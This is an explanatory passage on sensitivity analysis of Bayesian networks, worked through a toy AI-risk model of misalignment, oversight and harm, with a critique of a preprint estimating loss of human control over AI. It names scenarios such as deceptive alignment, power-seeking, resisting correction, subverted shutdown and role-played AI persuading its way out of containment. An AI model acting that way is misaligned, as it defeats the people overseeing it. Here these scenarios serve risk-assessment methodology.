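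When evidence has been entered, the slope can also change quickly just beyond the base value. Analysts therefore look at the vertex, the point on the hyperbola where the slope is 1 or −1. For the audit's false-alarm rate, the vertex is at x = 0.24. An analyst starting from a base value of 0.3 would find a sensitivity value of 0.7, which is below 1, the threshold for further investigation that Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli offer as a rule of thumb. But the vertex is only 0.06 lower, and below it the curve steepens, reaching a slope of −5.9 at x = 0.01.

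### Computing every slope at once

One way to find a slope is to change the parameter slightly, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Doing this for every parameter in a network with 100,000 of them takes at least 100,000 extra runs. The YODO ("You Only Derive Once") algorithm avoids these extra runs by using automatic differentiation, which developers also use to train neural networks.

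The algorithm first computes the probability of interest by summing out the other variables through a series of additions and multiplications. It then works backwards through the series, using the chain rule to find how much each intermediate number affects the result, until it has the derivative for every entry in every table. A short correction accounts for proportional covariation. If there is evidence, the algorithm does this once for the outcome and evidence together and once for the evidence alone, which gives all four constants of each sensitivity function.

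Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli timed the method on ten published networks using an ordinary four-core desktop computer. A network with 97,851 parameters took 0.18 seconds, compared with an estimated two and a half hours by nudging. The slowest network took 16 seconds, compared with about 41 hours. *You Only Derive Once (YODO)* (2022), the first paper on the algorithm, points out that the constants also show which parameters have no effect and whether raising a parameter raises or lowers the output.

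They also applied it to a network learned from data on disaster risk in 190 countries. The output was the probability that a country with a high risk of flooding has a high overall risk of humanitarian crisis. Of 183 parameters, the probability of high overall risk in a country that scores low on deprivation had the largest sensitivity value, 0.914. Its base value was 0.0012, or about one in 800. A dataset of 190 countries provides very little evidence about whether the right figure is one in 800 or one in 200.

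AI risk models are usually far smaller than these networks, and an analyst could find their slopes by brute force.

### Moving several parameters together

When two parameters vary, the sensitivity function gains a term in which they multiply each other. For misalignment and oversight,

P(H) = 0.01 + 0.04m + 0.45mo.

The slope for m is now 0.04 + 0.45o, so it depends on what the analyst believes about oversight. When o is at its base value of 0.3, the slope is 0.175, and it roughly doubles to 0.355 when o is 0.7. People who disagree about oversight will therefore disagree about how much misalignment matters.

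A function of n parameters can need 2ⁿ constants in its numerator and as many in its denominator, which comes to about two million for 20 parameters. Bolt and Renooij (2014), in *Local Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Multiple Simultaneous Parameter Shifts*, showed how to measure the local effect without computing these constants. They define an n-way sensitivity value as the slope of the output when all n parameters move together in a chosen direction. Its maximum is the length of the vector of signed one-way slopes. For m and o this is √(0.175² + 0.09²) = 0.197, and in the steepest direction m rises about twice as fast as o. An analyst who has run YODO already has the one-way slopes and can get the n-way values from them with almost no extra computation.

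But these values are still local. If m and o both move to the top of their ranges, 0.6 and 0.7, the one-way slopes predict that P(H) will rise from 0.045 to 0.151. It rises to 0.223, because the slopes leave out the extra harm from having more misalignment and worse oversight together. In a different three-node example, from Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, the parameters for two medical tests have sensitivity values of only 0.015 and 0.060 for the probability of a disease. Changing either parameter alone barely affects that probability, but it climbs steeply when both rise.

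The steepest direction may also lead to values that nobody considers plausible. With all five parameters of P(H) included, that direction consists almost entirely of raising P(H without M). A step of 0.05 along it would raise the parameter to nearly 0.06, twice the top of its range.

### A limit on how far the output can move

Chan and Darwiche proved a limit that holds for every Bayesian network, whatever its structure. It concerns odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. If a parameter of a true-or-false node changes by any amount, then

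|change in the output's log-odds| ≤ |change in the parameter's log-odds|.

So if the parameter's odds grow sixfold, the output's odds can grow or shrink by a factor of six at most.

The proof first limits the slope, which is the rate at which an output probability p changes with a parameter q. The slope is never steeper than p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]. A tiny change in any probability x changes its log-odds by that change divided by x(1 − x), so this limit means that the output's log-odds never change faster than the parameter's. Adding up the tiny changes gives the result for a change of any size.

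Raising m from 0.2 to 0.6 in the example network multiplies the odds of misalignment by six, from 0.25 to 1.5. After a warning, P(M given E) rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so its odds also grow by a factor of six, from 1.5 to 9. This change reaches the limit because M has no parents and is itself the output, so its odds before and after the audit always move in proportion. P(H) rises from 0.045 to 0.115, and its odds grow by a factor of only 2.8.

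The limit is reassuring when a parameter near 0.5 is uncertain by a few percentage points, but much less so for disputed parameters in AI risk. When m rises across its full range, from 0.05 to 0.6, its odds grow by a factor of 28.5. P(H) is 0.019 at the bottom of that range, and the limit would allow it to reach 0.35 at the top. It actually reaches 0.115, but the analyst has to run the network to find that out. If several parameters change, the limit applies to each change in turn, so the permitted factors multiply.

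The limit on the slope also shows where precision matters. Its numerator is small when the output is close to 0 or 1, so such an output can hardly move in absolute terms. Its denominator is small when the parameter is close to 0 or 1, so the output may be very sensitive to that parameter. The most fragile case is an extreme parameter with an output near 0.5. Chan and Darwiche give an example with two independent events, where the evidence reveals only that both happened or neither did. If the first event has a prior probability of 0.0001 and the second 0.9999, the evidence lowers the probability of the second to 0.5. If the first is impossible, the second drops to zero, so a change of 0.0001 in the parameter moves the output by 0.5.

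### The noise experiments

Before Chan and Darwiche published this result, a well-known set of experiments had suggested that imprecise probabilities did little harm. In *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (1996) converted a medical knowledge base on liver and bile diseases into a Bayesian network and extracted three smaller networks, which covered two, three and four diseases and had 42, 146 and 245 nodes respectively. The researchers then deliberately corrupted the probabilities.

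They wrote each probability as log-odds to base ten, added a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and converted the result back. They set σ to 1, 2 and 3. With σ = 1, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten, so a probability of 0.8 can easily become 0.29 or 0.98. With σ = 3, the typical factor is a thousand. In separate trials, they applied the noise to three kinds of parameter:

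- links, the probabilities that a disease produces a finding
- leaks, the probabilities that a finding appears without any of the listed causes
- priors, the probabilities of the diseases before any findings

Ten random versions of each combination, plus the three originals, made 273 networks. The researchers tested them on simulated patients generated from the full network, so they knew each patient's true diseases. Each patient's findings arrived in five phases, from symptoms the patient volunteered to biopsy results. A network's score was the average probability it gave to the correct diagnosis across all cases.

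More noise lowered the scores, but the losses were modest. Noise in the links lowered them the most, mainly by reducing the probability of diseases that the patient really had. Noise in the leaks instead raised the probability of diseases that were absent. Noise in the leaks and priors caused a sharp decline only at σ = 3. Henrion and colleagues concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and relationships is much more important than quantifying them precisely.

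They offered two explanations. One is that errors that average out don't affect the score. Suppose the correct probability of a disease is 0.7. A network that always reports 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average. A network that reports 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half also averages 0.7, so it gets the same score. The other explanation is that the correct answers were often close to 0 or 1, where noise can hardly change them. When all the findings were entered, the original networks gave the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.978. Chan and Darwiche's limit on the slope predicts this sort of robustness.

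Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2000), however, held in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* that such experiments allow no decisive conclusions about how sensitive Bayesian networks are. Chan and Darwiche reported that the networks they tried were more sensitive than the earlier studies seemed to suggest.

### Why rare harms are a harder case

Henrion and colleagues warned that networks used for prediction might be more sensitive than networks used for diagnosis. A doctor can order more tests until the answer is nearly certain, and the findings then outweigh errors in the priors. A model of AI catastrophe is mostly used to predict, from its causes, an event that has not happened, so there are few findings to correct such errors. The medical networks also used noisy-OR, which cannot represent a barrier such as oversight, and the researchers cautioned that other kinds of table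 might behave differently.

Their score is also a poor guide when the outcome is rare. Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.045. A network that reports exactly this scores 0.045² + 0.955² = 0.914 on average. A network that reports 0.0045 understates the risk tenfold but scores higher, at 0.951. The researchers acknowledged that their score could favour wrong answers in this way. An error of four percentage points makes little difference to an average over many diagnoses, but a regulator assessing a possible catastrophe needs to know whether its probability is 4.5% or 0.45%.

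Noise also raises the mean of a small probability, because the probability has much more room to go up than down. If P(H without M) is 0.01 and receives noise with σ = 1, its median stays at 0.01 but its mean rises to nearly 0.06. P(H) is linear in this parameter, so its mean depends on the parameter's mean and rises from 0.045 to about 0.083. An expert who is unsure whether a small probability is ten times too high or too low should therefore expect more risk than the best guess implies.

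Perhaps the most important difference is that the 1996 experiments drew each error independently, so many could cancel out. Henrion and colleagues did not test systematic bias and suggested it for further work. Experts on AI risk may well err in one direction across a whole model, because somebody who is too worried about misalignment will often be too worried about oversight. Halving the odds of all five parameters behind P(H) from their base values gives a P(H) of 0.013, and doubling them gives 0.133, about ten times as high. If each of the five errors were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the rest, they would all go the same way only one time in sixteen.

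## What does a tornado diagram show, and what does it hide?

A tornado diagram is a bar chart of a one-at-a-time analysis. Each parameter has a horizontal bar that runs from the lowest to the highest output the parameter can produce within its range. The bars are ordered from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, so the chart narrows downwards like a tornado. Unlike a slope, the length of a bar takes account of how wide the parameter's range is.

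The tornado diagram comes from decision analysis, a field that helps organisations choose between options by writing out the probabilities and the stakes. Howard (1988) gave an early account of the diagram in *Decision Analysis*. Eschenbach (1992) reported in *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* that it was already common among decision analysts.

### Building the diagram

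The example network requires eleven runs, one with every parameter at its base value and two for each of the five parameters, at the low and high ends of its range.

| Parameter | Range | P(H) at low end | P(H) at high end | Length of bar | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.05 to 0.6 | 0.019 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.175 |
| P(O) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| P(H given M and O) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.069 | 0.048 | 0.06 |
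| P(H given M without O) | 0.01 to 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| P(H without M) | 0.001 to 0.03 | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.80 |

Drawn to scale, with a vertical stroke at the base result of 0.045, the bars look like this:

```
P(M)                            ==========|===========================
P(O)                               =======|=============
P(H given M and O)              ==========|=========
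P(H given M without O)                  ==|=======
P(H without M)                         ===|=====
```

The length of each bar here is the slope multiplied by the width of the range. P(H without M) therefore has the shortest bar despite having the steepest slope, because its range is narrow. The bar for P(H given M and O) is twice as long, even though its slope is the flattest, because its range is much wider.

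The bars are also lopsided. P(M) can lower the result by 0.026 and raise it by 0.070, because the base value of 0.2 is much nearer the bottom of its range than the top. A reader who saw only the base result would not know that it could worsen by more than it could improve.

A tornado diagram doesn't show how far a parameter has to move before the result becomes unacceptable. Suppose a regulator will tolerate a P(H) of up to 0.06. All five bars cross that threshold. Eschenbach recommends often pairing the tornado with a spiderplot, which draws a line for each parameter and so shows the value at which P(H) reaches 0.06. P(M) has to rise 43 per cent from its base value, to 0.286. P(H without M) has to nearly triple, to 0.029, almost the top of its range.

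### How the ranges decide the order

The documentation for Analytica, a modelling program, gives four ways to choose the low and high values. According to Analytica's *Tornado charts*, an analyst can use the same two values for every input, pick values for each input separately, vary every input by the same percentage, or run every input between two percentiles of its distribution. The worked example varies every input by plus or minus 10 per cent. (A group of AI researchers has used the program to map arguments about losing control of AI, according to a case study, Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*)

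Applying plus or minus 10 per cent to the example network changes the order:

| Parameter | Low and high values | Length of bar | Place | Place with experts' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.18 and 0.22 | 0.0070 | 1 | 1 |
| P(H given M and O) | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.0060 | 2 | 3 |
| P(O) | 0.27 and 0.33 | 0.0054 | 3 | 2 |
| P(H without M) | 0.009 and 0.011 | 0.0016 | 4 | 5 |
| P(H given M without O) | 0.045 and 0.055 | 0.0014 | 5 | 4 |

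These bars don't show how uncertain anyone is about the inputs. For the three harm probabilities, each bar is a fifth of what that route contributes to the base result (0.030, 0.008 and 0.007), which the analyst already knew. Varying every input by the same percentage makes sense when the inputs are measurements of similar precision, but not when experts put one probability between 0.001 and 0.03 and another between 0.1 and 0.9.

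The order of the bars can even depend on whether a node is named for failure or success. Suppose the modeller replaces "oversight fails", at 0.3, with "oversight works", at 0.7. Varying the new figure by ten per cent either way gives 0.63 to 0.77, so the probability of failure runs from 0.23 to 0.37 instead of from 0.27 to 0.33. Although nobody's beliefs have changed, oversight's bar grows from 0.0054 to 0.0126 and moves from third place to first.

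Percentiles avoid this problem, but they depend on the distribution the analyst fitted. With the ordinary beta distribution fitted to P(O) earlier, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.10 and 0.70, so the bar keeps its length of 0.054. With the PERT distribution, they are about 0.19 and 0.49, and the bar is half as long. Oversight can therefore rank clearly second or level with P(H given M without O), depending on which distribution is fitted to the same expert's answers.

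A bar also doesn't show how plausible the values along it are. Felli and Hazen (2004), in *Javelin Diagrams*, extended the tornado diagram to cover this by giving each uncertain parameter a distribution and calculating the probability that a decision would change.

Since the ranges have so much influence, someone who wants a particular answer can get it by adjusting them. Saltelli and colleagues, drawing on the economist Edward Leamer, warn that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks acceptable. They want anyone who audits a model used in policy to check whether its input uncertainties are inflated or deflated. Each bar in a tornado diagram therefore needs its range and the source of that range printed beside it. I would put little weight on a published ranking that lacks them.

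### How the base values decide it too

Even if everybody agrees on the ranges, they may not agree on the base values at which to hold the other parameters. The two groups in the example who put P(M) at 0.05 and 0.6 would draw different diagrams from the same network:

| Length of bar | P(M) held at 0.05 | P(M) held at 0.2 | P(M) held at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| P(O) | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0.162 |
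| P(H given M and O) | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.144 |
| P(H given M without O) | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.080 |
| P(H without M) | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

The bar for P(M) has the same length in every column, because the analyst moves P(M) across the same range whatever its base value. The other bars vary a lot. For the group that doubts misalignment, the second-longest bar is harm without misalignment. For the worried group, oversight has the longest bar and P(M) comes third. That group already thinks misalignment is likely, so it has more to learn about whether anyone would catch it.

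An analyst who averages the groups' probabilities and draws one tornado diagram gets a ranking that neither group would accept. Drawing a separate diagram for each group would be better.

### What happens when several parameters move

The longest bar in the tornado diagram ends at 0.115. If all five parameters are at the high ends of their ranges, P(H) is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.426,

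nearly four times as high. Nothing in the diagram warns the reader of this.

Adding the bars together doesn't give the right answer either. The five upward swings are 0.070, 0.036, 0.024, 0.021 and 0.016, and adding them to the base result of 0.045 gives 0.212. The other half of the 0.426 arises because the parameters multiply each other. For example, more misalignment makes each failure of oversight more dangerous. The downward swings add up to 0.081, which would take P(H) below zero, but with all five parameters at their low ends P(H) is about 0.002.

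Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, made a general case against one-at-a-time analysis using geometry. Rescale each input so that its range has length one, with the base value in the middle. The possible combinations of two inputs then form a square, those of three inputs a cube, and those of ten inputs a ten-dimensional hypercube. A one-at-a-time analysis starts at the centre and moves along one axis at a time, so it never gets further than ½ from the centre. All its points are therefore inside a sphere of radius ½ that just touches the faces of the cube. With n inputs, the sphere's share of the total volume is

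π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ × Γ(n/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions.

| Number of inputs | Share of the space inside the sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

With ten inputs, at least 99.75 per cent of the space is outside the sphere. The analysis covers even less than the remaining 0.25 per cent, because it only visits points on the axes, which Saltelli and colleagues call a "hypercross". The corners, where every input is at an extreme, are √10 / 2 = 1.58 from the centre, more than three times as far as a one-at-a-time analysis can go.

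I think the argument shows convincingly that one-at-a-time analysis can miss a lot, but the percentage does not measure how much it misses in a given model. Any finite set of runs has zero volume, including a thousand runs scattered at random. Scattered runs are better because they include combinations of changes that one-at-a-time runs leave out. If the output is a sum of separate effects, one-at-a-time runs are enough to predict those combinations, and Saltelli and colleagues exempt models proved to be linear. A Bayesian network without evidence is a partial exception because P(H) is linear in each parameter. The bars are therefore exactly right about single changes, but parameters from different tables multiply each other, and the bars miss the effect of those products. In the example, that effect is about half of the worst case.

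One-at-a-time analysis remains very common. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), a summary for general readers, Saltelli estimated that about 96 per cent of the sensitivity analyses published in 2014 used it. He and his colleagues suggest several reasons. The results are easy to explain, because any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. Modellers also tend to trust their base values and don't want to stray far from them, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs move at once. A less respectable reason they give is that moving all the inputs together may produce a range wide enough to embarrass whoever commissioned the model.

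### Grouped bars

An analyst can use a tornado diagram to show the effect of moving several parameters at once by giving the group a single bar. The analyst sets all the parameters in the group to their low ends, then all of them to their high ends. Saltelli and colleagues list the ability to treat a group as one factor among the desirable properties of a sensitivity method, partly because it spares readers long tables.

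In the example network, grouping misalignment with oversight gives a bar from 0.014 to 0.223. This bar is 0.209 long, while the two separate bars add up to 0.150.

Grouping the three harm probabilities gives a bar from 0.008 to 0.106. Its length, 0.098, is exactly the sum of the lengths of the three separate bars. They add this way because each combination of states uses only one row of H's table, so the three parameters never multiply each other. The grouped bar is slightly longer than the bar for P(M). An analyst who groups only the harm probabilities would therefore report that the consequences of misalignment matter more than its probability, whereas the ungrouped diagram ranks P(M) far above each harm probability.

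So the choice of which parameters to group needs a justification, just as the choice of range does. A good one is that the parameters share a source of error. If one expert supplied all three harm probabilities and tends to be too pessimistic, moving them together represents a mistake the expert could have made.

### A tornado diagram for loss of human control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint posted in June 2026 that has not been peer-reviewed, uses grouped bars. Its model estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The model is a bowtie diagram, a format from industrial safety, with the feared event in the middle. The threats that could cause it are on the left, along with barriers that might stop each threat. Its consequences are on the right, along with barriers that might limit each one.

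The probability of losing control by one route is the base rate of the threat multiplied by the failure probabilities of the barriers against it. For recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable, the base rate is 0.15. The barriers are containment, limits on computing power and alignment techniques, which fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.45. The probability of losing control by this route is therefore 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 ≈ 0.016.

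| Threat | Base rate | Range | Probability that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.108 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.110 | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment (hiding misaligned aims) | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.135 | 2.7% |
| Loss of corrigibility (resisting correction) | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.124 | 1.5% |
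| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.156 | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.248 | 2.5% |

The contributions add up to about 12.4 per cent, but adding them assumes that the threats never occur together. To turn this side of the bowtie into a Bayesian network, a modeller would make each threat and barrier a node without parents. Each route would be a node that is true when its threat occurs and all its barriers fail, and control would be lost if any route were true. If the routes were independent, the network's probability of losing control would be less than one percentage point below the sum.

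The preprint gives every input a triangular distribution, whose density rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one and then falls linearly to the highest. The simulation drew a value for each input 1,000 times and recalculated the probability of losing control each time. The median was 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of results fell between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent. The median is a little above 12.4 per cent because four of the six threat ranges extend further above the base rate than below it.

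The tornado diagram shows how the result changes when groups of inputs are set to the low and high ends of their ranges. When all six threat rates move together, the result ranges from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent. Varying the alignment techniques, which appear as a barrier against three of the threats, gives a range of about 11.5 to 14.1 per cent. International governance and shutdown mechanisms change the result by about 5 or 6 per cent of its value in either direction, and access controls by about 4 per cent.

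The longest bar covers 9.7 percentage points and the 90 per cent interval only 3.1, although both use the same ranges for the threat rates. The interval shows where the result usually falls if every input varies independently, so that high draws mostly cancel low ones. Each threat rate lands in the top tenth of its range in at most about one run in fifty, so all six would land there together in fewer than one run in ten billion. The bar shows what the model gives if all six rates are wrong in the same direction, but not how likely that is.

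I think the preprint is wrong to present its narrow interval as a sign of robustness. The errors in its estimates are unlikely to be independent, since anyone who underestimates how hard it is to align AI systems will probably set the rates for power-seeking, deceptive alignment and loss of corrigibility too low. The simulation also draws a separate failure probability each time a barrier appears, so alignment techniques can be strong against self-improvement and weak against deception in the same run. The preprint does acknowledge that correlated failures could make the risk higher than its model suggests.

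The diagram's ranking depends partly on how the inputs are grouped. The threat rates come first partly because all six are in one group, whereas the model's 17 barrier probabilities are split into small groups or left out. Moving all 17 together from one end of their published ranges to the other changes the result from about 7 to about 22 per cent, a longer bar than the one for the threat rates. A policymaker who read the published diagram would conclude that the threats matter more than the defences, but grouping all the barrier probabilities together would reverse that conclusion.

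A more basic problem is that the low severity score on the right-hand side of the bowtie is not evidence that the barriers there are effective. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, given that control is lost, and concludes that mitigation usually works. But its formula multiplies each consequence by the probability of losing control, so the 1.85 already includes the large chance that control is not lost. Dividing by that probability, 12.8 per cent, gives a severity of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together.

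Little evidence supports the ranges. According to the preprint's notes, many of the inputs are inferences, not figures stated in any source. The failure probability for containment, 0.5 to 0.7, rests partly on informal role-playing games in which one player, acting as an AI, tries to persuade another to let it out. The preprint also reports that its result agrees with published estimates, including Carlsmith's figure of more than 10 per cent and the philosopher Toby Ord's one in ten. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the preprint cites both men's estimates in setting its inputs.

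The model gives about 4 per cent when every threat rate and barrier is at the low end of its range, and about 30 per cent when all are at the high end. This spread assumes that the ranges are right, but most of them extend only 0.1 or less on either side of the base value. The preprint itself cites an expert survey in which estimates of the probability of losing control of superintelligent systems ran from 10 to 80 per cent.

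## How do global measures divide the uncertainty among many probabilities?

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain parameters at once and calculates how much of the spread in the output each one causes. It needs a second-order distribution for every parameter, not just the range that a tornado diagram uses.

The simplest choice for the example network is to treat all values in a range as equally likely and to draw the five parameters independently. The average P(H) is then 0.096, about twice the base result of 0.045. The increase comes entirely from the ranges, because four of the five extend further above the base value than below it and so have midpoints above it (0.325 instead of 0.2 for P(M), for example). P(H) has a standard deviation of 0.061 and a variance of 0.00367.

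### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up that variance. A parameter's first-order index is the share it causes by itself. If θ is the parameter and f is the output,

S = Var(E[f given θ]) / Var(f).

To calculate the numerator, the analyst fixes θ at one value, averages the output over all the other parameters, repeats this for every value of θ, and takes the variance of the averages. For P(M), again written m, the averages lie on a straight line:

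E[P(H) given m] = 0.0155 + 0.2475m.

The variance of a uniform distribution is its width squared divided by 12, so m has a variance of 0.55² / 12 = 0.0252. The variance of the averages is then 0.2475² × 0.0252 = 0.00154, which is 42 per cent of 0.00367.

The total index also includes every interaction that the parameter takes part in:

T = E[Var(f given every parameter except θ)] / Var(f).

To calculate the total index, the analyst fixes all the other parameters, measures how much the output varies as θ moves, and averages the result over all the settings of the others. For P(H given M and O), the slope is m × o, so the total index uses the average of (mo)², which is 0.0249. Multiplying by the parameter's variance of 0.0533 gives 0.00133, or 36 per cent of the output's variance. The first-order index uses the square of the average slope, 0.13² = 0.0169, and comes to 25 per cent. Averaging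 the squares gives more weight to cases where misalignment and failed oversight are both likely, which is where this parameter matters most.

| Parameter | Bar in the tornado diagram | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.096 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| P(O) | 0.054 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| P(H given M and O) | 0.048 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| P(H given M without O) | 0.027 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| P(H without M) | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

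The first-order indices add up to 0.84. Interactions cause the other 16 per cent of the variance. The total indices add up to 1.17 because an interaction between two parameters counts towards both of their totals.

A research funder can use the first-order index to estimate how much the variance would fall, on average, if the true value of one probability were known. For P(M), the average reduction in the variance of P(H) would be 42 per cent, but the actual change would depend on the value found. The variance would fall by 97 per cent if P(M) turned out to be 0.05, but rise by 57 per cent if it turned out to be 0.6, because the doubts about oversight and harm would then have more effect on P(H).

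Total indices are mainly useful for deciding which parameters to ignore. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli describe the usual practice of setting a parameter with a small total index to any reasonable constant. P(H without M) has a total index of 0.01, which seems small enough to qualify. But if the group that puts P(M) at 0.05 is right, and P(M) is fixed at that value, P(H without M) causes 61 per cent of the remaining variance. An index calculated over the whole range of a disputed parameter can therefore lead analysts to ignore the probability that one side of the dispute most needs to know.

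### Why oversight drops to third place

The tornado diagram ranked oversight slightly ahead of P(H given M and O), but the Sobol indices ranked it well behind. The order is already reversed in the first-order indices, which leave interactions out, so the reversal does not depend on the interactions that one-at-a-time analysis misses.

The real cause is the values at which the two methods hold the other parameters. The tornado diagram holds them at their base values, while a first-order index averages over their ranges. In this network, averaging has the same effect as holding them at the middle of their ranges. Two of the midpoints affect the comparison:

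- The midpoint for P(O) is 0.4, compared with a base value of 0.3. P(H given M and O) only matters when oversight has failed, so its influence grows by a third.
- The midpoint for P(H given M without O) is 0.105, compared with 0.05. Working oversight then prevents less harm, so the influence of P(O) shrinks by about an eighth.

The midpoint for P(M) is also higher, but that increases both influences equally. If the analyst redraws the tornado diagram with the other parameters at their midpoints, the bar for P(O) is 0.077 long and the bar for P(H given M and O) is 0.104. With uniform distributions, each first-order index is proportional to the square of the redrawn bar's length, so the indices and the redrawn bars always rank the parameters in the same order.

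The Sobol ranking should therefore not be treated as a correction of the tornado diagram, because it depends on the distributions assumed for the probabilities. The expert who supplied the range for P(O) gave a best guess of 0.3, but the uniform distribution has a mean of 0.4. PERT distributions, which peak at the best guess, give an average P(H) of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 0.028, less than half the figure under uniform distributions. The first-order indices become 0.50 for P(M), 0.17 for P(O), 0.19 for P(H given M and O), and 0.04 and 0.02 for the remaining two, so P(O) now matters almost as much as P(H given M and O). A modeller who reports only the uniform version would steer money away from oversight research because of an assumption that no expert made.

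### When slopes and Sobol indices must agree

Under some conditions the two approaches are bound to give the same ranking, which provides a useful check on published results. Suppose that:

1. nobody has entered any evidence
2. the parameters are independent, with at most one uncertain entry in each row of a table
3. each parameter's distribution has its mean at the base value
4. all the distributions have the same variance.

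Without evidence, the output is linear in each parameter, and parameters from different tables only ever multiply each other. Averaging over independent parameters then gives the same result as setting each of them to its mean, which by the third condition is its base value. So the average output given θ is a straight line whose slope is the ordinary one-at-a-time slope at the base values. The variance of that line is the squared slope times the variance of θ, and therefore

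S = (sensitivity value)² × Var(θ) / Var(f).

When all the variances are equal, the first-order index is proportional to the squared sensitivity value, and the two rankings are identical.

The example network with uniform ranges violates the third and fourth conditions. P(H without M) has the steepest slope in the network but the smallest index, mostly because its variance is about 360 times smaller than that of P(M).

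Squaring the slopes also makes first-order indices look more concentrated than the slopes themselves. A parameter with a tenth of another's slope has a hundredth of its index. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli found that Sobol indices fell much faster than sensitivity values down their list of parameters. They took this as a sign that one-at-a-time analysis overstates the importance of most parameters, but squaring alone would produce much of that pattern.

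The rule does not hold for conditional probabilities. Given evidence, the output is a ratio of two linear functions, so its average does not equal its value at the average parameters.

### Borgonovo's delta

Variance is only one way to measure uncertainty, and it gives extreme results a lot of weight. Borgonovo's delta, named after the decision scientist Emanuele Borgonovo, compares whole distributions instead. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, give the formula as

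δ = ½ E[ ∫ |π(y) − π(y given θ)| dy ].

Here π(y) is the density of the output when everything varies, and π(y given θ) is its density once θ is known. The integral measures the area between the two curves, and the expectation averages that area over the possible values of θ. Delta is 0 if learning θ would leave the output's distribution unchanged, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when all the parameters are learned together.

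A small version of the example can be done by hand. Let P(M) be either 0.05 or 0.6, and P(O) either 0.1 or 0.7, with even odds in both cases and the other parameters at their base values. There are four equally likely results:

| | P(O) = 0.1 | P(O) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| P(M) = 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| P(M) = 0.6 | 0.061 | 0.223 |

Learning P(M) rules out two of the four results and doubles the probability of the other two from ¼ to ½. With a sum in place of the integral, delta is half the total absolute change in the four probabilities. Each changes by ¼, so the delta for P(M) is 0.5. Learning P(O) also rules out two results, so its delta is 0.5 as well. The first-order Sobol indices, by contrast, are 0.53 for P(M) and 0.28 for P(O).

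The deltas are equal because delta doesn't measure how far apart the results are. They would be the same if 0.223 were 0.9, so delta is a poor guide for somebody who mainly fears the worst case. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on the scale, as Francom and Nachtsheim point out, so an analyst who switches from P(H) to its logarithm gets the same deltas. The Sobol indices change with the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the index for P(M) rises from 0.53 to 0.75, the index for P(O) falls from 0.28 to 0.23, and the interaction between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02. People who argue about AI risk often think in factors of ten, which suits a logarithmic scale, while expected harm depends on the probability itself. Analysts who report Sobol indices should state which scale they used.

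In practice, delta can also rank inputs differently from the Sobol indices. Francom and Nachtsheim compared the measures on a ten-input model of how metals deform under stress. The same input ranked first on every measure, but input 3 ranked second on the Sobol indices and input 7 ranked second on delta. The top three inputs were also closer in importance on delta.

### Estimating the indices by random sampling

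For most models no formula gives the indices directly, so analysts estimate them with Monte Carlo methods, which run the model on random inputs. The standard procedure for d parameters has four steps:

1. Draw N random sets of all the parameters and call this list A. Draw another N sets independently and call this list B.
2. For each parameter, make a mixed list, which is a copy of A with that one parameter's values taken from B.
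3. Run the model on every set in every list. There are d + 2 lists, so this takes N(d + 2) runs.
4. For the first-order index, average f(B) × (f(mixed) − f(A)) over the N rows. For the total index, take half the average of (f(A) − f(mixed))². Divide each by the variance of the output.

The first average works because a row of B and the matching row of the mixed list share only one parameter. If their outputs tend to be high together, that parameter must be responsible. The second works because a row of A and the matching mixed row differ only in that parameter. Suppose a row of A contains the base values, and the row of B has 0.6 for P(M). The row of A gives 0.045 and the mixed row gives 0.115, so the row contributes half of 0.07², or 0.00245, to the average for P(M). Over many rows that average settles at 0.00195, which is 53 per cent of the output's variance.

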